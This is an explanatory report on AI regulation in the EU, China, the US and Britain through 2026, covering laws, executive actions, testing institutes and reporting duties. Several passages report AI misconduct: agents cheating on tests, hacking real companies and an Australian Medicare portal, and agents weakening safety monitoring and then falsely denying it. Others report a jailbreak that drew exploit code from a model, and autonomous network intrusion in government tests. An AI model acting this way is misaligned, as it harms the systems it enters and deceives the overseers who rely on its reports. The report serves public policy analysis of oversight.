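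The EU passed the postponement fairly quickly. The Commission proposed it on 19 November 2025, and the SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that negotiators agreed in May after failing in April. It came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the high-risk rules would have applied. A Cypriot minister, in a statement on the *Artificial Intelligence* page of the EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service, called the package proof that Europe can act with "unity, ambition and speed". But the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the EU made mostly cosmetic changes and gave itself more time.

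The amendment delayed rules, but it also added the ban on "nudification" apps and similar systems. The ban took effect just over a year after the Commission proposed the wider package. The EU can evidently legislate within about a year when the harm is specific and politicians agree that it should stop.

### China's administrative route

China had binding rules on public chatbots two years before the EU's duties on general-purpose models applied. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published a draft on 11 April 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT came out. It and six other agencies issued the final rules, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in July, and they took effect on 15 August.

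The Measures apply to companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China. These companies must use lawfully obtained training data, respect intellectual property, protect personal information and label certain generated content. If a service produces illegal content, the company must stop it, correct the model and report the matter. A service that could influence public opinion also needs a security assessment and must register its algorithm with the regulator.

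The agencies changed the rules considerably between April and July. The draft would have made companies guarantee that their training data was true and accurate, which no developer of a large model could do. The final version requires them to take effective steps to improve that data. It also exempts organisations that develop AI without offering it to the public, so the Measures, like most product rules, do not cover a company's internal research.

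China's agencies could issue the Measures quickly, without a new vote in the legislature, because existing laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information already gave them the power. The State Council, China's cabinet, put a general AI law on its legislative plan in 2023, but the legislature had not passed one by the end of 2025.

The American order against Mythos and Fable in June 2026 was faster still, and it too relied on powers a legislature had granted long before. So law can move quickly, and so can some legislatures. California enacted SB 53 only a year after its governor vetoed a stricter bill. SB 53 mostly required what large developers already did, whereas the AI Act covered dozens of uses in 27 countries and depended on standards nobody had written. A law takes longer when more parties have to agree and when they have more technical detail to settle.

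International agreements do worst on both counts. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) says that negotiations take years, while developers update AI systems monthly or even weekly. It adds that when countries introduce rules at different times, gaps open between them.

China's fast rulemaking also makes censorship easier. The Measures require providers to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that could undermine state power. An agency that can regulate chatbots in four months without a vote can censor them just as quickly, and Chinese citizens have little means of stopping it. A democracy could also delegate powers to an agency without copying the censorship, but it would have to add the checks that China leaves out, and those checks take time.

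### What can change in 18 months

Even a law that passes quickly usually gives companies time to prepare. The SAFE draft in the US Congress, for example, allows 18 months for most of its measures. One way to judge that interval is by how much cheaper a given AI capability becomes in the meantime.

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. Suppose it costs $10,000 to have AI search a company's software for weaknesses on the day a bill passes, and the law takes effect 18 months later. If the price of that task fell at the average rate, it would drop about 47-fold, to $213, by the time the law took effect. Over the 16 months by which the EU postponed its rules on high-risk uses, the price would fall about 31-fold at the same rate.

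The result depends heavily on the task. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates that the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark and 3.2-fold a year on another. At those rates, the cost would fall about 121-fold and 6-fold over 18 months. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* also describes the decline as rapid but uneven across tasks.

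Even the lowest of these figures is a problem for a law that assumes only a few rich organisations can afford a dangerous capability, because a small criminal group may be able to afford it by the time the law takes effect. Lawmakers would do better to assume that any capability that alarms them when they draft a bill will be cheap by the time the bill becomes law and takes effect.

But a falling price does not make every rule obsolete. A developer's duty to compensate people its model harms applies whether the model costs a cent or a dollar to run. The calculation also measures the price of using AI, so it does not directly show how quickly a limit on training compute goes out of date. And it tracks the price of a fixed level of performance, while the newest models keep improving. *The Price of Progress* found that the cost of running frontier models was rising 3- to 18-fold a year. A law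 aimed at the few companies that build those models could still cover the right companies after 18 months, though their models would differ from the ones its drafters had in mind.

Prices also don't show how fast institutions adopt AI. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that adoption is slow, a rule on medical AI that arrives two years late may still take effect before most of the harm occurs.

### What experts expect

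Bengio and colleagues list the mismatch between the pace of AI development and traditional governance cycles as an institutional obstacle to managing risk. In February 2026, they reported that AI agents could reliably complete some coding tasks that take a programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. They also found that 12 companies had published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, while only a few jurisdictions had begun to require such practices.

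European experts were more pessimistic in a survey by Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025), *Governing rapid technological change*. It asked how likely it was that AI would develop too fast over the next ten years for governments to keep up, "resulting in regulatory gaps". Of those who answered, 81% thought this likely or very likely, and the rest were neutral.

Ojanen and colleagues used a Policy Delphi, in which experts answer questionnaires separately and explain their reasons, and the organisers use the answers to design another round. This method is meant to bring out disagreements and options, whereas a conventional Delphi sends the group's results back to its members so that they can revise their views, often until they converge.

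In April 2024, Ojanen and colleagues invited 203 experts to join a panel. Twenty-two answered the first round and 19 the second. Twelve people answered both, so the panel had 29 members. They came mainly from universities, think tanks, campaign groups and EU institutions. Two people in the first round and one in the second came from industry.

The 81% is therefore about 18 people. They answered that question only in the first round and did not revise their answers after seeing those of others. Roughly nine in ten of the invited experts did not take part, and those who did may worry more than most about weak regulation. The statement was also easy to agree with, because nearly any new technology creates some gap in the law. The survey is fair evidence that European specialists expected gaps, but it cannot show how large or harmful the gaps will be.

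One panellist disputed that lawmaking has to keep pace with AI, arguing that regulation sets out values that new technologies have to meet and so need not change with each invention. A ban on discrimination in hiring, for example, applies to an employer who uses a model that did not exist when the legislature passed the ban. This argument is strong where legislators can specify the harm. It is less useful for a danger such as loss of control over AI, where officials need to know which test a model should pass and the right test may change every year.

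Ojanen and colleagues asked their panel what would keep the AI Act up to date. The panel ranked money and staff for enforcement highest, followed by powers to amend the rules without a new law. It gave a lower rank to defining AI in technology-neutral terms, an approach the EU often favours.

### Laws that can change after they pass

A legislature can write a law so that parts of it can change later. Each of the several ways to do this gains speed by giving up some certainty or democratic control.

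**Delegation.** The legislature sets the aims and a regulator fills in the details. Under the AI Act, the Commission can adopt "delegated acts" to revise, for example, the training compute threshold above which the law presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk. Digital Watch's *The implementation of the EU AI Act* reports that the Commission expects to clarify such thresholds through delegated acts.

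The Parliament and the Council keep some control. A delegated act takes effect only if neither objects within three months, and either can extend that period by another three. Either can also withdraw the Commission's power at any time, or stop its renewal after five years. Amending the Act this way is much quicker than the three years the original took, but elected representatives can only accept or reject the Commission's text. Companies also lose certainty, because a model that falls below the threshold when they plan it may be above it when they finish.

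EU law allows delegation only for "non-essential elements", so the Commission could not have banned nudification apps by itself. California delegated even less, because its legislature has to enact any new definition of a frontier model that officials recommend. That protects democratic control but requires another round of lawmaking.

A legislature can grant emergency powers by deciding in advance what an official may do in a crisis. A statute might let a regulator suspend a model for 30 days if tests showed that it could help someone make a biological weapon. The suspension would then lapse unless a court or the legislature renewed it. The regulator could act within hours, using a power that lawmakers had debated calmly beforehand.

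A company could lose its main product overnight, which creates severe uncertainty. Temporary powers may also become permanent. Under the US National Emergencies Act of 1976, an emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it. Jimmy Carter declared one over Iran in 1979, and presidents kept renewing it for more than four decades. An expiry date is a weak safeguard if the official who holds the power can also extend it. But without a purpose-built power, a government may improvise, as the United States did with export controls in June 2026.

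A statute can set a broad requirement and leave technical standards bodies to work out how to meet it. The AI Act gives little detail on the methods that developers of high-risk systems should use, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Standard Setting* explains that lawmakers expected experts to supply that detail and revise it as the state of the art changed. Following the standards is voluntary, but a company that follows an official one gets a "presumption of conformity", meaning authorities assume it has met the matching legal duty unless someone shows otherwise.

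In principle, engineers can update a technical standard without new legislation, but missing standards were one of the main reasons the EU postponed its AI rules. For general-purpose models, the EU got guidance sooner by using a code of practice, which was only about two months late. The code has less legal force than a standard because it does not give companies the same presumption of conformity.

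Standards also shift decisions from elected politicians to specialists, many of whom work for the companies that must comply. In the Policy Delphi, 80% of the second-round panel opposed continued reliance on industry self-regulation through standards, conformity assessments and codes of practice. That figure needs some caution because few panellists came from industry. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* proposes a fixed timetable for reviewing and updating international safety standards, which would be a partial remedy.

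**Review clauses** require officials to re-examine a law by a set date. The AI Act tells the Commission to review its list of banned practices every year, according to FPF's (2024) original timeline. A review forces officials to notice what has changed, but the legislature still has to act on the findings. A sunset clause is stronger because the law expires unless the legislature renews it. That gives lawmakers a reason to act, but it also encourages the law's opponents to delay renewal.

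Regular review also makes it harder for companies to plan and gives lobbyists another chance to influence the law each time. The 2026 amendment added a ban but also postponed the high-risk rules, so reopening a law can loosen it as well as tighten it. Ojanen and colleagues cite a study by the legal scholar Pablo Ibáñez Colomo, who found that European telecoms law had coped with large changes in technology, but that legislators' commitment to applying it flexibly had weakened over time. An adaptable law still needs politicians who want it to work and a regulator able to use its discretion.

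## What US governments have done about frontier models since 2025

Most of the leading AI developers are American, so the United States is the main test of whether governments can steer frontier models. Three state legislatures have passed laws on these models, but Congress has not. The president has acted through an executive order, export controls and requests to companies. Each step matters to the extent that it changed what developers did.

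Trump began by repealing Joe Biden's 2023 order, which had required frontier developers to share safety test results with the government. He then largely left the industry alone, as Loesel recounts in *Washington Doesn’t Need Beijing’s AI Playbook* (2026). For more than a year, the states made most of the rules.

### The three state laws

California was the first state to enact a safety law for frontier models, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. New York followed with the RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025. In July 2026, Illinois became the third state to enact such a law and the first to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

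| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (AI Safety Measures Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
| First duties apply | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes, from 2028 |
| Usual deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |

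Illinois places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Developers there have 24 hours to report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, Capitol News Illinois reported.

The penalties are small. California can seek up to $1 million per violation, and New York up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, $1 million is 0.2% of that revenue, and the leading developers earn far more. A fine that small would not persuade a company to give up a profitable release. The laws probably have more influence through publicity and the legal risk of making a false statement. New York and Illinois cannot have fined anyone yet, because neither state's law applies until January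 2027.

Lawyers disagree about whether the three laws amount to a national standard. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls them a de facto national standard, since developers offer the same systems across the country. Levi and colleagues see an emerging patchwork. For disclosure, "national standard" seems more accurate, because a company that meets the strictest state's rules will largely satisfy the other two.

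The Illinois audit is the duty most likely to change what developers do. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill, according to the Daily Herald, but that doesn't prove the law is ineffective, because a careful company can benefit from a rule that also binds its careless rivals. The bigger weakness is that auditors will check each company against its own standards, as the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) points out. A developer with a vague framework could pass while one with exacting commitments fails, so the audit might discourage ambitious commitments even as it makes existing ones harder to break.

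The laws' sponsors do not think the laws are enough. On 3 September 2026, five legislators from the three states asked the frontier companies to negotiate a shared plan, verifiable by outsiders, for pacing development. Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026) wrote in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* that such a plan should not replace legislation, and that they were turning to the companies because AI was likely to advance faster than "the current speed of government action".

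### The June order

Washington's hands-off policy began to change in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking ability. On 2 June, Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), that directed agencies to design a voluntary procedure for developers.

The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model", using a classified benchmark of hacking ability. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The government and the developer choose those partners together. An earlier draft of the order allowed 90 days, while some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security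 Executive Order* (2026).

The benchmark measures only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not meet the definition. The order also expressly withheld authority for any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

The order by itself probably changed little. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) mentions nearly two years of earlier cooperation with US agencies on testing before release. The order did give the government a more organised way to cooperate on testing, and a say in who got a model first.

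### The withdrawal of Fable and Mythos

Ten days later, the government took compulsory action against Anthropic, which had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a small number of trusted partners. Anthropic withdrew both after receiving a letter from the Commerce Department on the evening of 12 June.

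Researchers at Amazon produced the jailbreak that worried officials. They got Fable to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. In Anthropic's later tests, weaker models such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and every model tested could reproduce the exploit. If those results are right, the ability that worried officials was still widely available after the order took Fable away from the public.

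Anthropic also objected to the standard the order implied. It argued that every safeguard in the industry has narrow weaknesses of this kind, so recalling every model with one would stop nearly all new releases.

Anthropic nevertheless made changes to get its models back. It trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The classifier blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, but it also flags harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic promised the government expanded early access to important new models and their safeguards, quick notice of serious jailbreaks, and computing power for government tests. The government let some US organisations use Mythos again from 26 June, and Anthropic restored access to Fable on 1 July.

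The company considered the flaw minor and would not have withdrawn its best products for 19 days on its own, so the government did steer its behavior, whether or not the reason was good.

### Whether a chatbot's answer is an export

The Commerce Department told Anthropic in a letter, which Bloomberg published on 16 June, that it needed a licence to export two of its models. The department can impose such a requirement by writing confidentially to a single company. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the directive as the first known American use of export controls of this kind. Congress gave the department power over exports, but it is doubtful that this power covers people typing questions into a chatbot.

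Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains the difficulty of treating access to the model as an export. Sending a model's weights abroad would be an export. Giving a foreign engineer in California access to them would probably count too, because the rules treat releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's country. But Fable's customers send prompts and get answers without ever seeing its weights or source code. The department said in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

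The government could reply that customers can extract some of a model's abilities through distillation. The essay compares this with ordinary software, whose source code engineers can sometimes reconstruct from the finished program. The rules do not treat sharing the finished program with a foreigner as a deemed export. If the possibility of such laborious reconstruction does not turn access into a release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation would.

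The provision the department cited was also a poor fit, because it concerns military-intelligence uses by users from certain countries, including Russia and China, whereas the letter covered foreign nationals generally. A Biden-era rule would have created an export category for model weights, but the Trump administration had rescinded it in May 2025.

The essay calls the directive's legal backing "novel and uncertain". Legion Legaltech challenged the directive in court on 23 June, and the government lifted the controls a week later. Anthropic had complied from the first evening, so the directive worked without the government having to win a case. Export controls are therefore a powerful tool in an emergency but a risky basis for permanent policy, because a company with more to lose from complying might fight them in court.

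### GPT-5.6 and de facto licensing

On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose participation it had disclosed to the government. OpenAI said the government had requested the limited release, which it called a short-term step, and that such a process should not become "the long-term default". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had been planning an open launch. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

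Altman's statement is unusually good evidence because it describes what OpenAI would have done without the government's request. The request delayed a broad launch by at least 12 days. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI called its cooperation voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's situation. But the government had just forced a competitor's best models off the market.

Adam Conner, who works on technology policy at the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that the directive against Anthropic was an implicit threat to every other developer. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, he writes that the government now determines what standards a frontier model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. He argues that each action looks limited, but together they work like a licensing regime. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning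 Foundation for American Innovation, had reached much the same conclusion by the end of June.

Early access shows how quickly a voluntary arrangement can become compulsory in practice. The June order described the choice of trusted partners as a collaboration. In mid-July, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC report, cited two people familiar with the matter as saying that the government was now deciding which organisations got the latest models. A White House official denied that the government approved releases. But a request differs little in practice from an approval requirement if companies expect to suffer for refusing.

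The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August but declined to publish it. In *The Many Open Questions*, an analysis for the legal publication Lawfare, Conner (2026) noted in October that the framework was still secret. Outsiders did not know which models it covered, who could see it, or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with other governments. Such a restriction could affect safety, because Anthropic had also worked with Britain's AI Security Institute to test Fable's safeguards before launch.

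There are no public criteria for becoming a trusted partner either, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). As an example of how a president could abuse this, Conner says the White House could secretly approve the Republican National Committee, but not the Democratic National Committee, for early access to a new model before an election. Nothing suggests this has happened, but under a secret system voters would have no way to find out.

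Conner thinks a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model. He wants Congress to grant a temporary power to do so, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a way for Congress to overrule the president. Anthropic holds a similar position, even though it would be subject to the power.

### The September accord

During the summer, AI agents cheated on tests and hacked real companies, and by September several heads of AI companies were calling for a slowdown. Trump dismissed the issue as a "hoax". Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) quotes him as writing that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and that the government already had "tremendous" power over the companies. House Speaker Mike Johnson said the companies could regulate themselves.

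On 29 September, the White House reached an accord with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. It contained four commitments and no dates. The companies agreed on dates on 3 December, at a meeting with the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

- By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
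- By 31 January 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will aim to have an independent committee of its board meet to review compliance.

The accord is voluntary, carries no penalties, and sets no date by which the auditors must finish their work. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor for very little work.

The promised controls are meant to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They respond directly to the summer's incidents, some of which involved unreleased models. The June order, by contrast, dealt with the period shortly before release.

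It is too early to know whether the accord will change anything. A company that hires an auditor by the end of 2026 would be a year ahead of the first compulsory audits in Illinois. But METR was already assessing Anthropic's models and safety practices before the accord. Better evidence of change would be a company delaying a model because an auditor found a serious problem.

Two weeks before the accord, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups urged the Senate to make standards and independent audits mandatory. They argued that voluntary transparency goes only as far as companies allow. The accord does not resolve that objection, because if a signatory misses a deadline, the government can only complain or use some unrelated power against the company, as it did in June.

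### Three bills in Congress

Eleven AI bills cleared committee in Congress over the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

The FRONTIER Act shows why agreement is difficult. Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, sponsored the first version, which would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. That made it unpopular with some safety advocates and Democrats. Trahan's revised bill leaves stronger state laws in place, but this seems to have made Republican support harder to keep, and Obernolte has not formally joined it.

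None of the three main proposals is law. Each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but Hashim and colleagues found important differences:

| Proposal | Who tests | How the government could block a model | Conditions on developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | It could stop a model it judged dangerous | No binding federal safety standards |
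| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | It could withhold approval | No release of an advanced model without approval |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | The Commerce Secretary could block release or issue emergency orders to halt | Government safety standards, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

Under MONITOR, a model stays off the market until the new regulator approves it, so a regulator too short of staff to reach decisions would slow the industry down. Under a law that lets officials block a model but requires no approval, the same regulator would let dangerous models through.

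SAFE goes furthest on liability. Its clause on unintended actions could matter even if the regulator missed a danger, because a victim could sue without waiting for an official to act.

SAFE's weakness is that most of its measures, apart from the emergency orders, would take effect only 18 months after enactment. If the bill were enacted in March 2027, they would apply from September 2028. The emergency power would be available almost immediately, so it would cover part of that gap, and it would give the government a clearer legal basis for stopping a model than it had in June 2026.

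All three bills will lapse if they have not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them in the new Congress, and the president, who has opposed restrictions on AI companies, could still veto them.

### Control without a statute

The events of 2026 are strong evidence that governments have some power over frontier AI. In June, US officials got two companies to withdraw or hold back three of the world's most capable models, without a new regulator or a treaty. They did so even though the administration regularly cites competition with China as a reason not to regulate.

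The June order may also be the start of a more lasting system of oversight. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that the order lays the groundwork for a mandatory system, even though it disclaims one, because it creates a government benchmark for when a model crosses a dangerous threshold. A later Congress could make the procedure compulsory and extend it beyond hacking, and on this reading it would need only the political will to do so.

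Critics see the same events as the government controlling companies without passing laws. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* treats the June order as part of a wider style of governing that relies on executive discretion and bypasses ordinary rule-making. Axios' *AI+ Government* calls the result a "shadow AI policy" that shapes the industry through interventions in individual companies, without spelling out the rules.

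The choice of Anthropic adds to the suspicion, because the company had been in a dispute with the administration over limits on the military use of its models, and the Defense Department had tried to designate it a supply chain risk. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that officials were retaliating against the company and were not seriously alarmed by Fable. The request to OpenAI two weeks later counts somewhat against that explanation, since OpenAI was not in the same dispute, but the government has published too little for anyone to rule it out. If the motive was retaliation, the withdrawal still proves that the state has power over developers, but it is much weaker evidence that the state can direct that power at the most dangerous models.

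Most of this would end without the president's support. A new president could revoke the June order as easily as Trump revoked Biden's, and could ignore the accord. A court could also decide that access to a model is not an export. Companies that expect either outcome have less reason than they would under a statute to make expensive, long-term changes, such as redesigning how they develop models.

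The steering so far has also been narrow. It delayed model releases by days or weeks and changed who could use the models first. The directive of 12 June affected work inside Anthropic only because it barred foreign employees from using the models, and American researchers could still use them to build the next generation. People who want governments to set the pace of AI development therefore have one encouraging precedent for the use of state power, but no American government has yet used it for that purpose.

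## Whether regulators have the expertise and independence the task needs

In June 2026, US officials got two of the world's most capable models withdrawn within hours. It is much less clear whether they chose the right models. Officials with that power need to know what a model can do, hear about problems in time to act, and be able to overrule a company or politician who dislikes their conclusions. Governments have made real progress in measuring what models can do, but much less in getting early warning of problems or giving officials that independence.

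### Measuring what a model can do

Britain offers the best evidence that a public body can test frontier models. In November 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation within the British science ministry, tested OpenAI models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network. AISI had built the network with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had reviewed the design, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

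Each model had to plan an attack, carry out a long chain of steps and recover from its failures without human help. The AI Security Institute (AISI) had left a weak route into its earlier networks for models to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that Zero Energy had stronger defences and no such route, so a model had to discover its own way in.

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
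|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Twelve runs is a small sample, but the result is hard to attribute to luck. A model with a 78% success rate would succeed in all 12 runs only about 5% of the time. Both Astra models also formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its simulated networks before.

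Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes the limits of AISI's test. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, so the result does not describe the publicly available version. No security team was watching the network, which was also smaller than most companies' and had no real users. A setup error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI intended, as if they already had a foothold. The test is therefore better evidence that the models can move through a well-defended network than that they can break into one from outside.

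AISI spent five months building a test called Zero Energy and expected it to stay difficult for some time, but models solved it the first time AISI used it. Running the test was cheap by comparison, with 12 runs of GPT-6.2 Astra costing about $2,000 at the median price. The main shortage is of people who can design new tests faster than models solve them.

A model's failure on a test is more expensive to interpret than a success. GPT-5.6 Sol might have solved Zero Energy with more time or different instructions, but evaluators can find out only by paying for more attempts. AISI warned in July that cheap tests can understate what a model can do, and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive" (MLex, *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns*, 2026).

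Hacking is also one of the easier dangers to measure, because testers can see whether a model got into the network. Nobody has an equally clear test of whether a model will stay under human control. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that AISI has told the British government that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems. If a law required officials to certify that a model was controllable before its release, they would have to make a judgement that the science cannot yet support.

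### Staff and money

AISI had about 100 employees in May 2026 and £360 million of government backing, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Its American counterpart is CAISI, which the Trump administration has renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported in July that AISI had more than three times CAISI's staff and almost six times its funding.

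Published figures for the American centre's 2026 budget differ because some leave out its share of a government technology loan. Congress gives the centre $10 million a year, and the loan money brings the 2026 total to about $15 million. The Institute for Progress estimated that a minimal version of the centre would need $26 million a year, and that carrying out every task assigned to it in the administration's AI Action Plan would take $84 million. The president requested $27 million for 2027. To match Britain's spending as a share of the government budget, the United States would need to spend $850 million.

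The gap between AISI and the American centre may show in their results. Transformer noted that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses found by AISI and none found by the American centre. This suggests that AISI found more, but companies choose what goes into those reports, and some American findings may have stayed confidential. Transformer also describes the centre's staff as some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, so the centre probably lacks staff and authority more than skill.

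Britain is increasing its lead. In October, the government announced another £120 million for AISI, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). But even AISI cannot match industry pay. Apart from senior leaders, its staff earn up to £145,000, and many turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies to work there. An institute can recruit 100 people this way, but a regulator that needed 1,000 would probably struggle to find enough who would accept so much less pay.

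### A testing duty is only as strong as the tester

OpenAI published a plan for federal regulation in June 2026. Its main provision would require developers to have frontier models evaluated by CAISI, the American centre, before release. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a clause-by-clause markup of the plan, Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, found that CAISI could not block a release, and that a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The requirement therefore "binds in proportion to CAISI's capacity", she wrote.

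Such a duty can fail quickly. Suppose the centre has two teams, and each needs four weeks to examine a model properly. Together they can examine 26 models a year. If five developers each release eight models that year, 14 of the 40 go on sale without a finished evaluation. If AI-assisted research then doubles the number of releases, 54 of the 80 do.

The teams could cover all 40 models by spending 2.6 weeks on each instead of four. But a rushed evaluation is more likely to miss a dangerous ability, as AISI's warning about cheap tests implies, and passing a weak test may make a model look safer than an untested one.

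If Congress required approval before release, as the MONITOR Act would, developers waiting for a decision would have equally strong reasons to lobby for a bigger testing budget and for easier tests.

OpenAI's plan would also have private auditors check companies every year. Khan points out that because there are only about five frontier developers, a government team might do the work faster and more independently than a new private industry. She also warns that if Congress overrode state laws before the federal tests existed, there would be a period with neither.

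### Finding out in time

Tests done before release cannot show what happens after release, so regulators also depend on companies to report problems. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not hear of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

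The reporting duty in California's SB 53 was already in force, but it probably would not have helped. The law counts a loss of control as critical only if it causes death or bodily injury. Reports go to California's emergency office, which has no duty to alert a foreign government whose system an AI agent has entered. To address a case like this, a law would have to cover unauthorised access even when it does little damage, and require the developer to tell the victim.

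Drafting that definition could take years. Khan cites a 2022 US law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. Four years after Congress passed it, officials still had not settled on a definition of the incidents that companies must report.

By 16 October OpenAI had voluntarily published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, Fortune reported, but most dated from May or June. A four-month delay matters because the developer may have released a stronger model in the meantime. Voluntary disclosure also makes companies hard to compare, because one that searches its records carefully and publishes what it finds will look more dangerous than one that stays quiet.

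The records may be incomplete. On 20 October, OpenAI described two recent cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied it. A reporting deadline is little use if the company doesn't know anything has happened. Evaluators who work inside the company, as Amodei and the SAFE draft propose, could check whether the monitoring works. AISI's researchers have no such access, and companies don't even tell them how the leading models were trained.

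### Independence from politicians

In April, the White House removed the American centre's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer attributes his removal partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. His replacement resigned after a few months. In June, the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked for publication to resume (Budd's office, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026), but by November the centre was still not publishing.

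In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. In November, an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), cited two anonymous former officials who said the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

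Critics fear that the White House could soften or suppress findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president might bring the centre more attention and money. Their view has some support, since the centre had little influence when it was further from the White House. It seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the June withdrawal, but Transformer found that the results had little effect on the decision.

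That kind of influence is less valuable if outsiders cannot see what the centre advised. When a testing body publishes its results, a president who ignores them has to explain why. If it reports privately to the president's staff, the public cannot tell whether the testers found nothing or the White House disliked what they found.

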